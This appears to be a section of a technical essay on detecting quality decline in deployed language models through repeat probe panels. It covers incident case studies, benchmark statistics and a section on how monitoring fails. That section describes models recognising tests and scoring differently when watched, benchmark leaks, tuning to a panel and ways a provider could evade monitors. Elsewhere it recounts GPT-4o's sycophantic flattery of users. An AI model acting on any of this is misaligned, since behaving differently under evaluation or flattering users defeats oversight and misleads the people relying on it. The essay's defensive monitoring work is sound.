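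These comparisons need as much data as any other test. By the formula for paired questions, detecting a four-point difference takes about 770 questions per comparison if 20% of the results flip. With 50 tasks, the tester would usually find no clear difference between the versions and could easily blame the one that happened to score lowest. With four comparisons, the significance threshold for each should also be stricter, such as 1.25%.

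Other measurements can help decide which comparison to make first. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* suggests that a lower pass rate together with many more tool calls may mean that the model needs extra steps to solve the same tasks. If the running time rises but the number of tokens does not, slow servers or the agent's software are more likely causes. Neither pattern is proof, but both are easy to record.

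## Whether the probes represent what the system is used for

A panel can detect a fault only if the fault changes the answers to some of its probes. If no probe tests the part of the system that broke, more repeats and better statistics won't help.

For detecting faults, a panel is representative if every kind of harmful fault would move the results of at least one group of probes by more than that group's minimum detectable effect. The panel doesn't need to include each kind of request in proportion to its share of traffic, and matching those proportions can cause it to miss faults. If a task makes up 1% of use, 100 requests picked at random have a 37% chance of including none of it, and one or two would be too few to show a decline.

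Each task's share of use matters later, when the tester estimates how much users have lost overall. A 40-point loss on a task that makes up 5% of use lowers the average over all requests by 2 points. The tester can calculate this from the usage figures, whatever the task's share of the probe panel.

A panel can fall short in three ways:

- Missing tasks. Users ask for translations, say, and no probe does.
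- Missing conditions. The panel has the right tasks but runs them only in short, new conversations, on one kind of hardware or at a quiet hour.
- Missing qualities. The inputs are fine, but the rule for reading the output ignores what got worse. A panel that marks only final answers can't register a change in tone, honesty or willingness to refuse.

Missing tasks are the easiest to find, because the tester can compare the panel with a list of what people do with the system. Conditions are harder to cover because each one multiplies the number of combinations. Five tasks, four context lengths, three hardware platforms and two session states (new or resumed) make 120 combinations. Asking 50 questions for each would take 6,000 questions. Asking three near-certain questions for each would take 360, which is enough to detect a breakdown in any combination but not a slight weakening.

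### Three bugs in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells it directly and through Amazon and Google. The bugs affected different parts of this setup.

The first began on 5 August, when some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for requests of up to 1 million tokens. This happened to 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing raised the share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

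On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear. Some replies to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one. This depended on the batch size and the model's configuration, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

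Before deploying a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system, and releases the change to a small group. These checks did not detect the problems users were reporting. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it may still pass a test that checks only the end result. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms and did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

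Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the faults on 9 September. Both had been fixed by then, and the older one had begun five weeks earlier. Anthropic thanked users in the notice for detailed reports that had helped isolate the faults.

Each bug would have moved the right probe:

| Fault | Probe | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests on long-context servers | Ordinary short questions, with a separate score for each session | Through the public service, in many separate sessions |
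| Unlikely tokens | A check of every reply for characters from the wrong script, and of all code for syntax errors | On each kind of chip |
| Loss of the most probable token | Prompts with one almost certain next token, such as a request to copy a word | On each kind of chip, under light and heavy load |

The character check takes little extra work because a tester can apply it to every reply the panel already produces. A working system should almost never put Thai into an answer about English grammar, so a single case is suspicious. If the fault corrupted one reply in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one corrupted reply. Anthropic has since added such tests to its deployment process.

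Border inputs, where two tokens are tied for most likely, are sensitive to small shifts but would be a poor choice for detecting the lost token. If the software loses one of the tied tokens, it outputs the other, which it already does half the time. A better probe is an input where the top token normally has a probability of 99.9%, because almost any other output is then a sign of a fault.

### What 16% of requests can hide

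Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose they scored 20 points lower. At the peak, the average over all requests would have fallen by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points. The formula for paired questions gives the size of panel that detects each loss in a single run, with 80% power and 10% flips (30% in the first row, since so large a loss causes many flips itself):

| Requests affected | Average loss | Questions needed |
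|---|---|---|
| All (a panel sent only to the faulty route) | 20 points | 50 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4 in the worst hour) | 3.2 points | 600 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 from 5 August) | 0.16 points | 240,000 |
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's Bedrock service) | 0.036 points | 4.8 million |

During the first three weeks, no affordable panel of ordinary questions could have detected the fault from its average score. Even in the worst hour, a panel of 100 questions would usually have missed it.

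Some users could have seen the full 20 points. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. At the peak, a person in a long coding session might have had one bad answer after another while a colleague noticed nothing. Both people's accounts would have been accurate, even though neither matched the average.

Stickiness also affects the tester. If 16% of sessions are on faulty servers and the tester runs the whole panel in one session, there is an 84% chance that no probe reaches a faulty server. If the tester splits the panel across 20 separate sessions, that chance falls to 3%. Scores for each session are then more informative than the total, because a few sessions will score far below the rest.

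An operator can avoid the dilution by sending the panel directly to each group of servers. But this fault arose when short requests went to long-context servers by mistake, so a tester who sent long requests to those servers might have missed it. Only a probe routed the same way as customers' requests was sure to have a chance of encountering the fault. Anthropic later cited this bug as its reason for planning to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

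### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026 exposed different gaps. The first, a lower default for reasoning effort, had little to do with gaps in the probes, because Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits. The company accepted the trade because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It then told users how to raise the setting, but most kept the default, and complaints continued until the company reversed the decision.

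Anthropic misjudged the margin here, which is the size of loss that users would accept. An outside tester who fixed the effort level in every request, as careful testers tend to do, could have missed the change completely. At least one group of probes should therefore leave every setting at the product's default. A drop in output tokens would probably have been the first sign, since the same change from high to medium effort cut them by 26% in LiveNerf's trial.

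The second change discarded the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. Claude Code was supposed to do this only once, to save money for people who came back to an old session, but a bug made it keep only the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product did not reveal the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find, one of them a display change that suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

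The probe for this fault is a resumed session. The tester gives the system a task with several steps, has it make a choice early on, waits 61 minutes, and then continues for five or six more turns, the last of which depend on the reason for that choice. The probe needs several turns after the break because the correct version also removed old reasoning on the first one, so the two versions differ only from the second turn after the break. A second session without the break serves as a control. The wait uses no computing, and many sessions can wait in parallel. Marginlab's daily tasks, the source of the alarm in January, would presumably have missed the bug because a new task doesn't resume an idle session.

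Each removal also changed the start of the conversation, so the servers could no longer reuse stored work from the previous request. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A tester who recorded how much stored input each request reused would have seen that amount drop in resumed sessions, even if every answer was still right.

The third change was the 100-word limit in the system prompt, which came with a 25-word limit on text between tool calls. The evaluations that Anthropic ran before the release did not include the one that later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation, but tasks on which the model has to explain its plan between steps are obvious candidates.

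One bad result from a broad set of evaluations is weak evidence, because some scores will fall by chance. Here, scores on the same evaluation fell for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the two models' results were independent, the chance that any of 20 evaluations would show a drop significant at the 5% level for both models by luck is about 5%. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how large the errors were, but removing one line of a prompt is easy, and the company was right not to wait for more certainty. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

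### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

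No test before release measured how sycophantic the updated model was, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Evaluations of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

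The A/B test was misleading because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the update had also added to the model's training as a reward. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so sycophancy could raise the score. A larger A/B test would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. OpenAI initially blamed the episode on too much attention to short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

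A panel can measure part of this quality with questions that have one right answer. The user objects to a right answer in one group of 100 questions and to a wrong answer in another 100. A healthy system might keep 90 of the right answers and correct 80 of the wrong ones. A more sycophantic version, which gives in more often, might keep 75 and correct 95. Both total 170, so the tester has to score the groups separately, as with the prime and composite numbers.

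Detecting flattery requires another kind of probe. The tester can submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and ask for a mark out of ten each time. If an update makes the model friendlier to everyone, both marks rise and the gap between them stays the same, but the gap grows if the update makes the model flatter its user.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It has also said that it will block a release if experts' impressions suggest a behaviour problem, even if the A/B results are good.

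### Conversations that go wrong without looking wrong

Most panels consist of single questions, so they measure only the first turn of a conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, by Ali Şenol, tested later turns. In the longer of its two experiments, three models each had 30 conversations of 100 turns, in which they had to track a budget, a warehouse, a laboratory or a project. Every turn reported some events and asked one question, and a program computed the correct answer.

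Accuracy was about 60% in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. In a second version, the model received only a correct summary of the current state and the latest message, and its accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65% to 71%. The summary was shorter, left out the model's own mistakes and supplied the correct state all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most.

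Şenol also tested whether someone who didn't know the right answers could notice the failure. He asked GPT-4o-mini for several replies at each turn and calculated three measures, each from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of pairs of replies that give the same answer. Coherence is high when successive steps of the reasoning don't contradict each other. Stability is how similar the replies are in wording and meaning.

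| GPT-4o-mini, full history | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose while almost every answer became wrong, and coherence fell only slightly. When Şenol replayed his first experiment, which used shorter mathematics problems, both rose for this model as accuracy fell. A model with the wrong number of crates in its records can still reason clearly from that number, and do so the same way every time.

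He then applied standard drift detectors, including CUSUM, to these measures and to accuracy. None gave a reliable early warning across the models. In the conversations with full history, the decline began almost at once, so the detectors had no healthy period to use as a baseline. In the version with correct summaries, only the difficulty of the questions changed, and it followed a planned schedule. Even there, rules developed on one model failed on the other two.

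Part of the problem is that one conversation contains little data. If a system answers 80% of questions correctly, an average over 20 turns can reliably detect only falls of about 24 points or more. Pooling the same turns from six conversations lowers this threshold to 10 points, and pooling them from 18 lowers it to 5. These figures assume the data is checked only once, and repeated checks raise the threshold. The lack of data doesn't explain the result for stability, which moved in the wrong direction and would have done so with any amount of data.

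The result is a reason for caution about monitoring without an answer key. *Evaluation Blindness* recommends that operators track the length of outputs, their similarity in meaning to baseline outputs, and how recent the retrieved documents are. These signs of change are useful and inexpensive to track, but a system that consistently gives similar, fluent, wrong answers may look fine on the first two.

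Şenol studied decline within a conversation, while a repeat test looks for decline from one month to the next. If a healthy system always does worse at turn 15 than at turn 1, that drop belongs in the baseline. The tester should run the same long conversations each time and compare turn 15 with turn 15 in the baseline. The turns compared should also be early enough that the healthy system is still right fairly often, because a system at 10% accuracy has little room to get worse. Şenol's models were small or old, and a stronger open model was too good for his hardest questions, so a current system would need harder or longer conversations.

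### GardenBench

One way to avoid gaps is to test many kinds of task. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tracker with just over 100 tests in 11 suites. Seven suites use images for tasks such as naming birds, counting clothes in a wardrobe, reading a shelf of books and planning a journey on a transit map. The other four use text, such as ciphers and logic puzzles. Running the whole set costs less than $50 and takes up to an hour. The published data cover about 16 models from 17 to 31 August 2026, though the most expensive ones did not run every day.

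The researchers report that scores changed enough from day to day to alter the ranking, and suggest that models may both improve and get worse after release. They found no lasting trend for any model. They give no error bars or rerun control, so readers have to do some arithmetic to judge the changes.

A model's score is the average of its accuracies on the suites, each of which has 5 to 12 tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model at 73%, the published accuracies imply a standard error of at most about 3 points for one day's score and about 4.5 points for the difference between two days. Both standard errors are smaller if the model answers many of the questions the same way every time. GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. If those are the true levels and neither model changes, GPT-5.5 will still score higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on roughly 40% of days if the standard errors are at their maximum, and on a third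 of days if they are half as large. Changes of rank between these two models are therefore no evidence that either one changed.

DeepSeek's two models had the largest swings. They can't read images, so they took only the four text suites, 35 tests in all, and their standard error could be as high as 7 points. The smallest suite has five questions about the model itself, and if one answer changes between right and wrong, a text-only score moves by 5 points. One of these questions asks for today's date, which is a poor choice for a repeat test of a model without tools.

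In a July trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and fell slightly the next day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest a connection with changes to the model that OpenAI announced on 29 July, but the fall came before the announcement. A fall is also expected by chance on the day after a record, and this record was within one standard error of the model's August average. None of the daily movement that the paper describes clearly exceeds sampling error, though some of it may be real. Running the set twice on the same morning for a few days would show how large the noise is, and would cost a few hundred dollars.

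Covering many tasks leaves few questions for each, which makes the individual suite scores noisy. With a pass rate of 80%, ten questions have a standard error of up to 12.6 points, while all 107 questions on one task would have 3.9. But if a fault takes 30 points off one suite, the overall score falls by only 2.7 points, less than the noise of a single day. The fault is much easier to detect in the suite's own score, where a 30-point drop averaged over a week is about six standard errors, given a well-measured baseline. Detecting a 5-point loss on one suite would take about 400 answers, or nearly six weeks at ten questions a day.

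A broad panel is therefore good at finding breakdowns if the tester checks each suite separately. If a provider's image processing failed, GardenBench would probably show it on the first day, while LiveNerf's 78 text questions would show nothing. LiveNerf is better at detecting a slight general weakening. A tester with the resources for both can use a few near-certain questions for every task and condition, and many boundary items for the one or two tasks that matter most.

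Breadth also helps only if the healthy system can do the tasks. No model got more than 18% on counting clothes or 12% on reading the bookshelf, so scores on 19 of the tests had little room to fall. The scores are low partly because the graders require an exact match with the expected text, so a correct answer with an explanation attached counts as wrong. Anthropic's models often added explanations despite instructions. If an update stopped them from doing so, their scores would rise without any gain in ability.

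### Keeping the panel representative

A tester can start with faults that have already happened, since nobody can list every fault in advance. These can go in a table with one row for each known fault and one column for each group of probes, with a mark wherever the fault would change that group's results. An empty row means a fault that no probes would detect, and if two columns have the same marks, one of the groups may be redundant. Other companies' incident reports are a good source of faults to add. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends keeping example inputs for every workflow, which would supply probes for the columns, and a shared database of errors and their solutions, which would supply faults for the rows.

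The marks should come from tests where possible. After an incident, the operator still has the broken version and can write a probe that fails on it and passes on the repaired one, which provides a positive control with a real fault. Anthropic did something similar after the bugs of 2025 by developing evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken versions of its software. A customer can't rerun a provider's broken version but can imitate some faults, for instance by deleting the earlier reasoning from a conversation.

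Adding a probe after every incident also makes the panel grow. Twenty groups with an alarm each need stricter thresholds than one, or false alarms will multiply. Some probes can wait for an occasion. The test of resumed sessions is most useful after a new version of the product, and the sycophancy questions after a new version of the model. (Old probes also need replacing for other reasons, such as leaks.)

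A panel built this way catches old faults when they return but may miss new ones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 further checks, all of which kept passing through most of its silent failures. The best detector was a person who looked at the product as a user would. The comparison is partly circular, as the paper admits, because the failures it collected were ones the tests had missed. Still, the system's developers now spend 30 minutes a week just using it, with no programming allowed, which has continued to find more than the automated checks. They also have a language model criticise the previous day's outputs. This review found real faults, including an invented statement, but had two bugs of its own, one of which made it report a cut-off reply that had never existed.

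User reports are the other check on the panel, and they played a large part in exposing Anthropic's faults in both years. They are hard to interpret because complaints rise and fall for many reasons, and Anthropic says the early ones looked like normal variation. When complaints rise but the panel's scores stay flat, the tester can turn ten of the complaints into probes and run them on the current version and an older one. If the older version does clearly better, the panel has a gap. If both do equally badly, users may be asking for something the system never did well.

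Records of real work can supply what individual complaints lack. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at AMD, analysed thousands of Claude Code sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of 2026. Anthropic's staff attributed what users saw mainly to product choices, such as changing default settings and making the model's thinking less visible. The company later confirmed real faults, the first of which began on 4 March, but its report doesn't explain a decline from the start of the year. Changes in the work itself could have contributed to any such decline. Benchmark scores in the same debate were little help because they came from different sets of questions. Where the sets overlapped, one researcher found only small differences.

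A tester can also use real requests to estimate how much use the panel leaves out. Each quarter, the tester randomly samples 100 requests, with the users' permission, and notes the task, the conditions and what the user needed from the answer. If 12 of them match no group of probes, the panel probably leaves out between 7% and 20% of use. Those 12 are the best material for new probes, starting with the ones where a bad answer would do the most harm.

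## Probes that are leaked, optimised against or recognised

A panel can cover everything that users do and still show no change while the system gets worse. There are four ways this can happen. Only some of them require anyone to intend it, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Cause | Does it need intent? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's questions enter the training data | No | Documented for public benchmarks, but no known case of a leak hiding a decline from a monitor |
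| Developers tune the system to the panel | Only a wish to pass, not to deceive | One close case (user ratings of GPT-4o), none involving an outside monitor |
| Probes get different treatment from ordinary requests | Usually, if the provider does it; no, if the model recognises a test | Models can often tell tests from real use, but there is no known case of a provider favouring a monitor's requests |
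| The recorded baseline is too low | No, though it can be deliberate | Experiments with athletes, no known case in AI monitoring |

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence of leaked questions. The 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source projects, so the problems and the programmers' original fixes are on the public web. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the problem, the fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model was unlikely to produce unless they were in its training data. A judge model rated each reply for signs of a leak. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to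 the other model.

All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to give details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI's audit shows that problems leaked, but it doesn't report how many of the 500 each model could reproduce. A model that can't recite a fix may still have learned something from it.

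Leaks matter most when questions are badly designed. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution, which a model can pass if it has memorised the original. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the problem didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced that option.

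The effect of a leak on a repeat test depends on when it happened. If the questions leaked before the baseline, both scores are too high and the error largely cancels when they are compared. But the leaked questions are poor probes, because a model that remembers an answer may still give it after its reasoning has got worse.

A leak after the baseline can completely hide a decline. Suppose a healthy system passes 60 of 100 questions. The provider then trains an update on data that includes ten of them, and the updated model passes all ten. On the other 90, it passes 50, down from 54. The total is still 60, although the pass rate on the questions that didn't leak has fallen from 60% to about 56%.

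If the tester has run the panel several times, the results for individual questions would reveal a leak. A question with a 60% pass rate has only a 0.6% chance of being answered correctly ten times in a row, so ten such questions all doing so would be a strong sign of a leak. A model needs new training to learn the leaked answers, unless it can look them up on the web, so a leak wouldn't hide a fault caused by lower precision or faulty routing alone.

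### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In a repeat test, the regularity is the relationship between the panel's score and how well the system serves its users. It may hold as long as nobody uses the score to choose between versions of the system.

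A probe panel can mislead a team even when nobody cheats. Suppose a team tries five ways of compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, and each lowers accuracy for users by one point. The panel has 1,000 questions and 10% of the answers flip, so the measured changes scatter around the true loss with a standard error of one point. The best of the five results will be about 1.2 points above the average, so that version will appear to gain 0.2 points and the team will release it in good faith.

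A rerun would remove the part of the 1.2 points that came from chance in the answers, but not the part that came from the choice of questions, because a version that happens to suit these 1,000 questions will suit them again. If all the scatter came from the questions, after four such rounds users would have lost four points and the panel would show a gain of more than half a point.

Nobody has documented a developer tuning a model to an outside monitor's questions. The nearest documented case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks helped both to train and to evaluate the model, though those clicks were not a fixed panel of questions. An operator can reduce the risk of such tuning in its own tests by using one set of questions to choose between versions and another to monitor the released version.

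### Requests that stand out

A provider could also give a monitor's requests better service than everyone else's. Chauvin and colleagues discuss two ways to do this that might evade their logprob method. The provider could identify the monitoring requests and keep its answers to them unchanged, or it could store old logprobs and return them after the model changes. Storing logprobs for every possible request would take far too much memory, they note, and storing them only for short requests would force testers to use longer, more expensive ones. They expect either trick to cause detectable inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, to harm the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

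Unequal treatment could also happen by accident. A monitor may pay for a faster tier than most customers, or always connect from a region with newer servers. In either case, results that are accurate for the monitor's own requests would be misleading about other people's.

A model may respond differently to a probe if it recognises it as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random pair with one of each, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could also tell the two kinds of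 prompt apart using the internal activity of six models, scoring above 70% on the same scale.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, and they depend partly on the method. In a separate check, Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in ratings of real sessions came from which model had written the replies, although this should have made no difference. The ratings therefore reflect writing style as well as signs of a test.

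There is also some evidence that models notice tests without being asked, and that noticing affects their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. They also cite several studies in which altering the internal signals linked to this recognition changed the models' safety-related behaviour. This is probably a greater concern for probes of honesty or refusals than for probes of arithmetic, because a model that recognises an arithmetic test still has to find the right answer.

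If a model recognises the same share of probes in the baseline and the repeat, the effect of recognition on the comparison largely cancels out. An update that changes that share can hide a real decline. Suppose a model scores 80% on ordinary requests and 84% on requests it recognises as tests. Before the update, it recognises half of the probes, so it scores 82%. The update makes it two points worse at everything, but it now recognises every probe, so it scores 84 − 2 = 82% again. No documented case shows this happening to a monitor, but the published studies weren't designed to look for it.

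### The 16-token minimum

Obstructing a test leaves the tester with no result, rather than the reassuring one that gaming produces. The 16-token minimum of September 2025 had this effect, whether or not that was the intent. The one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues were sending to GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail, although OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests.

Nobody has established a motive for the minimum. A company that wanted to stop outsiders from tracking its models would hardly have left its own API open, and a change in how OpenRouter connects to OpenAI could have had the same effect. The minimum blocked one-token probes on that route, but a tester could still monitor the model by requesting 16 tokens and using only the first. At the prices assumed earlier, one request an hour would then cost about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14.

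If a dashboard keeps showing the last successful result after a probe is blocked, a tester may wrongly conclude that the system is healthy. The dashboard should show "no data" instead, and a probe that stops working should trigger its own alarm.

### Low baselines and concussion tests

A baseline that is too low hides real losses, so anyone who wants a decline to go unnoticed has a reason to lower it. There is no documented case of an AI provider doing this. The problem is well known in sport, where researchers have measured how often it goes undetected.

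Before the season, many athletes take ImPACT, a computer test of memory, reaction time and similar abilities. They take it again after a blow to the head, and a drop from this baseline suggests a concussion. An athlete who doesn't want to miss games has a reason to do badly on the baseline test deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. The software flags a baseline as invalid if certain scores are suspiciously poor.

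In three experiments, researchers asked people to do badly and counted how many the software caught:

- Colorado College (2012) describes a study by the psychologist Kristi Erdal with 75 former college athletes. Eight of them (11%) lowered their scores without being flagged.
- Schatz and Glatts (2013), in *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT*, found that the automatic check missed 40% of people who had no guidance and 25% of those who had coaching. With additional indicators from the same test, the figures fell to 5% and zero.
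- Raab, Peak and Knoderer (2019), in *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators*, randomly assigned 77 people to do badly or to do their best. The software missed 20 of the 40 who did badly and flagged none of the other 37.

Chance can't easily explain the difference between 11% and 50%, because even with only 40 people, the 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. The participants and their instructions differed between the studies, so there is no single detection rate. According to Butler University, where Raab and Peak did their research, people who got some questions wrong passed unnoticed, while those who did extremely badly were caught. Erdal found the same.

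A stricter check would catch more sandbaggers. In the experiment by Raab and colleagues, 65% of them had at least one main score in the lowest 1% of the population. But about one honest person in 100 also scores that low on each measure, and some people score low for other reasons. *Experiences of Adversity and Validity of Baseline Concussion Testing* (2024) covered 6,495 student athletes, 6.7% of whom had an invalid baseline. The odds of a valid result were half as high for those who had experienced poverty only in adolescence as for those who had never been poor. The researchers could not tell deliberate underperformance from genuine difficulty.

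The percentages are not evidence about AI systems, but the same incentive could arise there. If a contract penalised a provider for any decline and let the provider record the baseline, the provider would benefit from a low one. A low baseline is more likely to have an innocent cause, such as a week of overloaded servers. In either case, a baseline that is only slightly too low will look normal.

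AI testers have some advantages over sports doctors. They can record the baseline themselves, on many days and from several accounts, and for an open-weight model they can compare the baseline with results from a copy on their own machines. If scores rise soon after the baseline and stay higher, and nobody has announced an improvement, testers should investigate, because the baseline may have included a fault.

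### What the defences cost

The obvious way to protect against leaks is to keep the questions private. OpenAI recommends tests written privately by experts, though it acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. Public questions take fewer resources, but switching to another public set gives only limited protection. OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where its audit had found fewer and milder leaks, but later found widespread faults in those tasks too.

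If a tracker keeps its tasks secret, as Nerf Bench does, outsiders can't check whether a reported decline rests on sensible questions and correct grading. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a similar argument about legal benchmarks, that publishing everything risks contamination but readers can't judge the findings if only some are published. Secrecy also doesn't hide the questions from the provider, which receives them every time the tester runs the panel.

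Before recording the baseline, the tester can publish a hash of the file containing the questions, answer key and grading rules, then release the file itself when the panel retires. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file of any length. With a modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to find another file that gives the same string, so anyone can check the released file against the hash and confirm that the tester didn't drop inconvenient questions after seeing the scores. The hash doesn't show that the questions were good or that the reported scores were honest. It also proves little if the tester published hashes for ten panels and later revealed only the one with the most striking result.

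A reserve set of questions can reveal that the regular questions have leaked or that the system has been tuned too closely to them. The tester splits 2,000 questions into two random halves, records a baseline for both, then uses one half regularly and the other only once or twice a year. If the score on the regular half holds steady while the score on the reserve falls, the regular half is no longer trustworthy. If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong from the baseline to the repeat, the change in each half's score has a standard error of one point and the difference between the two changes has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the comparison can reliably detect a gap of about 3.5 points. The tester has to write twice as many questions as the regular test uses.

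To avoid special treatment, the tester can send probes through the normal product from an ordinary account, in the same form as real requests. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" is easy to recognise. A realistic request is harder to spot, but it costs more and its longer answer is noisier. The tester can also send the same probes from the monitoring account and a new account on the same day. If the new account consistently gets worse answers, the monitor's results don't represent what other customers get.

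Fresh variants of a question make memorised answers useless. A template such as "a warehouse has A crates and ships B of them each day" can produce thousands of questions with different numbers. But the variants may differ in difficulty, and the tester loses some of the benefit of comparing answers to the same question. For a system that scores 80%, and whose answers to 10% of repeated questions change between right and wrong, using completely new questions each time would require about 3.2 times as many answers for the same precision. Variants of one template should fall somewhere in between. Training on the template can also teach a model to solve that type of problem without making it better at anything else.

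Passing several independent monitors with different panels is harder than passing one. Independent monitors also provide a check on the figures that developers choose to publish. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues give the example of a Gemini model that scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's own report and 65.2% in an outside test, though differences in prompts or grading may explain the gap. Their tracker, GardenBench, shows that independent monitoring need not be expensive. The monitors need separate questions as well as separate owners, because one leak can affect two trackers that draw on the same public benchmark. When panels with different questions disagree, the tester has to find out whether one has leaked or whether the fault affects only the tasks in the other.

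### Replacing a panel

Any panel eventually needs replacing because its questions have leaked, become too easy or stopped matching what users do. The old baseline doesn't apply to new questions, so to keep the series going, the tester runs the old and new panels on the same system for a while and measures the offset between their scores.

Suppose the old panel averages 58% over ten days and the new one 63%. The offset is five points, so a later score of 60% on the new panel corresponds to 55% on the old scale. If single runs of each panel have a standard deviation of 4 points, the offset has a standard error of

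√(4²/10 + 4²/10) = 1.8 points.

This error carries into every later comparison with the original baseline, and each further replacement adds another of the same size. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, so four replacements add 1.8 × √4 = 3.6 points. With ten runs in the original baseline and ten in the latest repeat, the minimum detectable effect is about 5 points with no replacements and about 11 after four. A substantial slow decline may therefore go undetected in a series that appears continuous for years.

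Running the panels together for 40 days instead of ten halves the error of each link. Replacing a quarter of the questions at a time leaves the total error unchanged. Each replacement adds only 0.9 points of error, because the other three-quarters of the panel stay the same, but renewing the whole panel takes four replacements, and 0.9 × √4 is again 1.8. Gradual replacement does let the tester keep comparing old questions with new ones and notice if their results start to diverge.

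The offset also has to stay the same when the system gets worse, which is a strong assumption. If a fault lowers the score by eight points on the old panel but only four on the new one, no fixed offset can convert one score into the other. The tester can check this by running a positive control, such as a lower reasoning effort, on both panels during the overlap.

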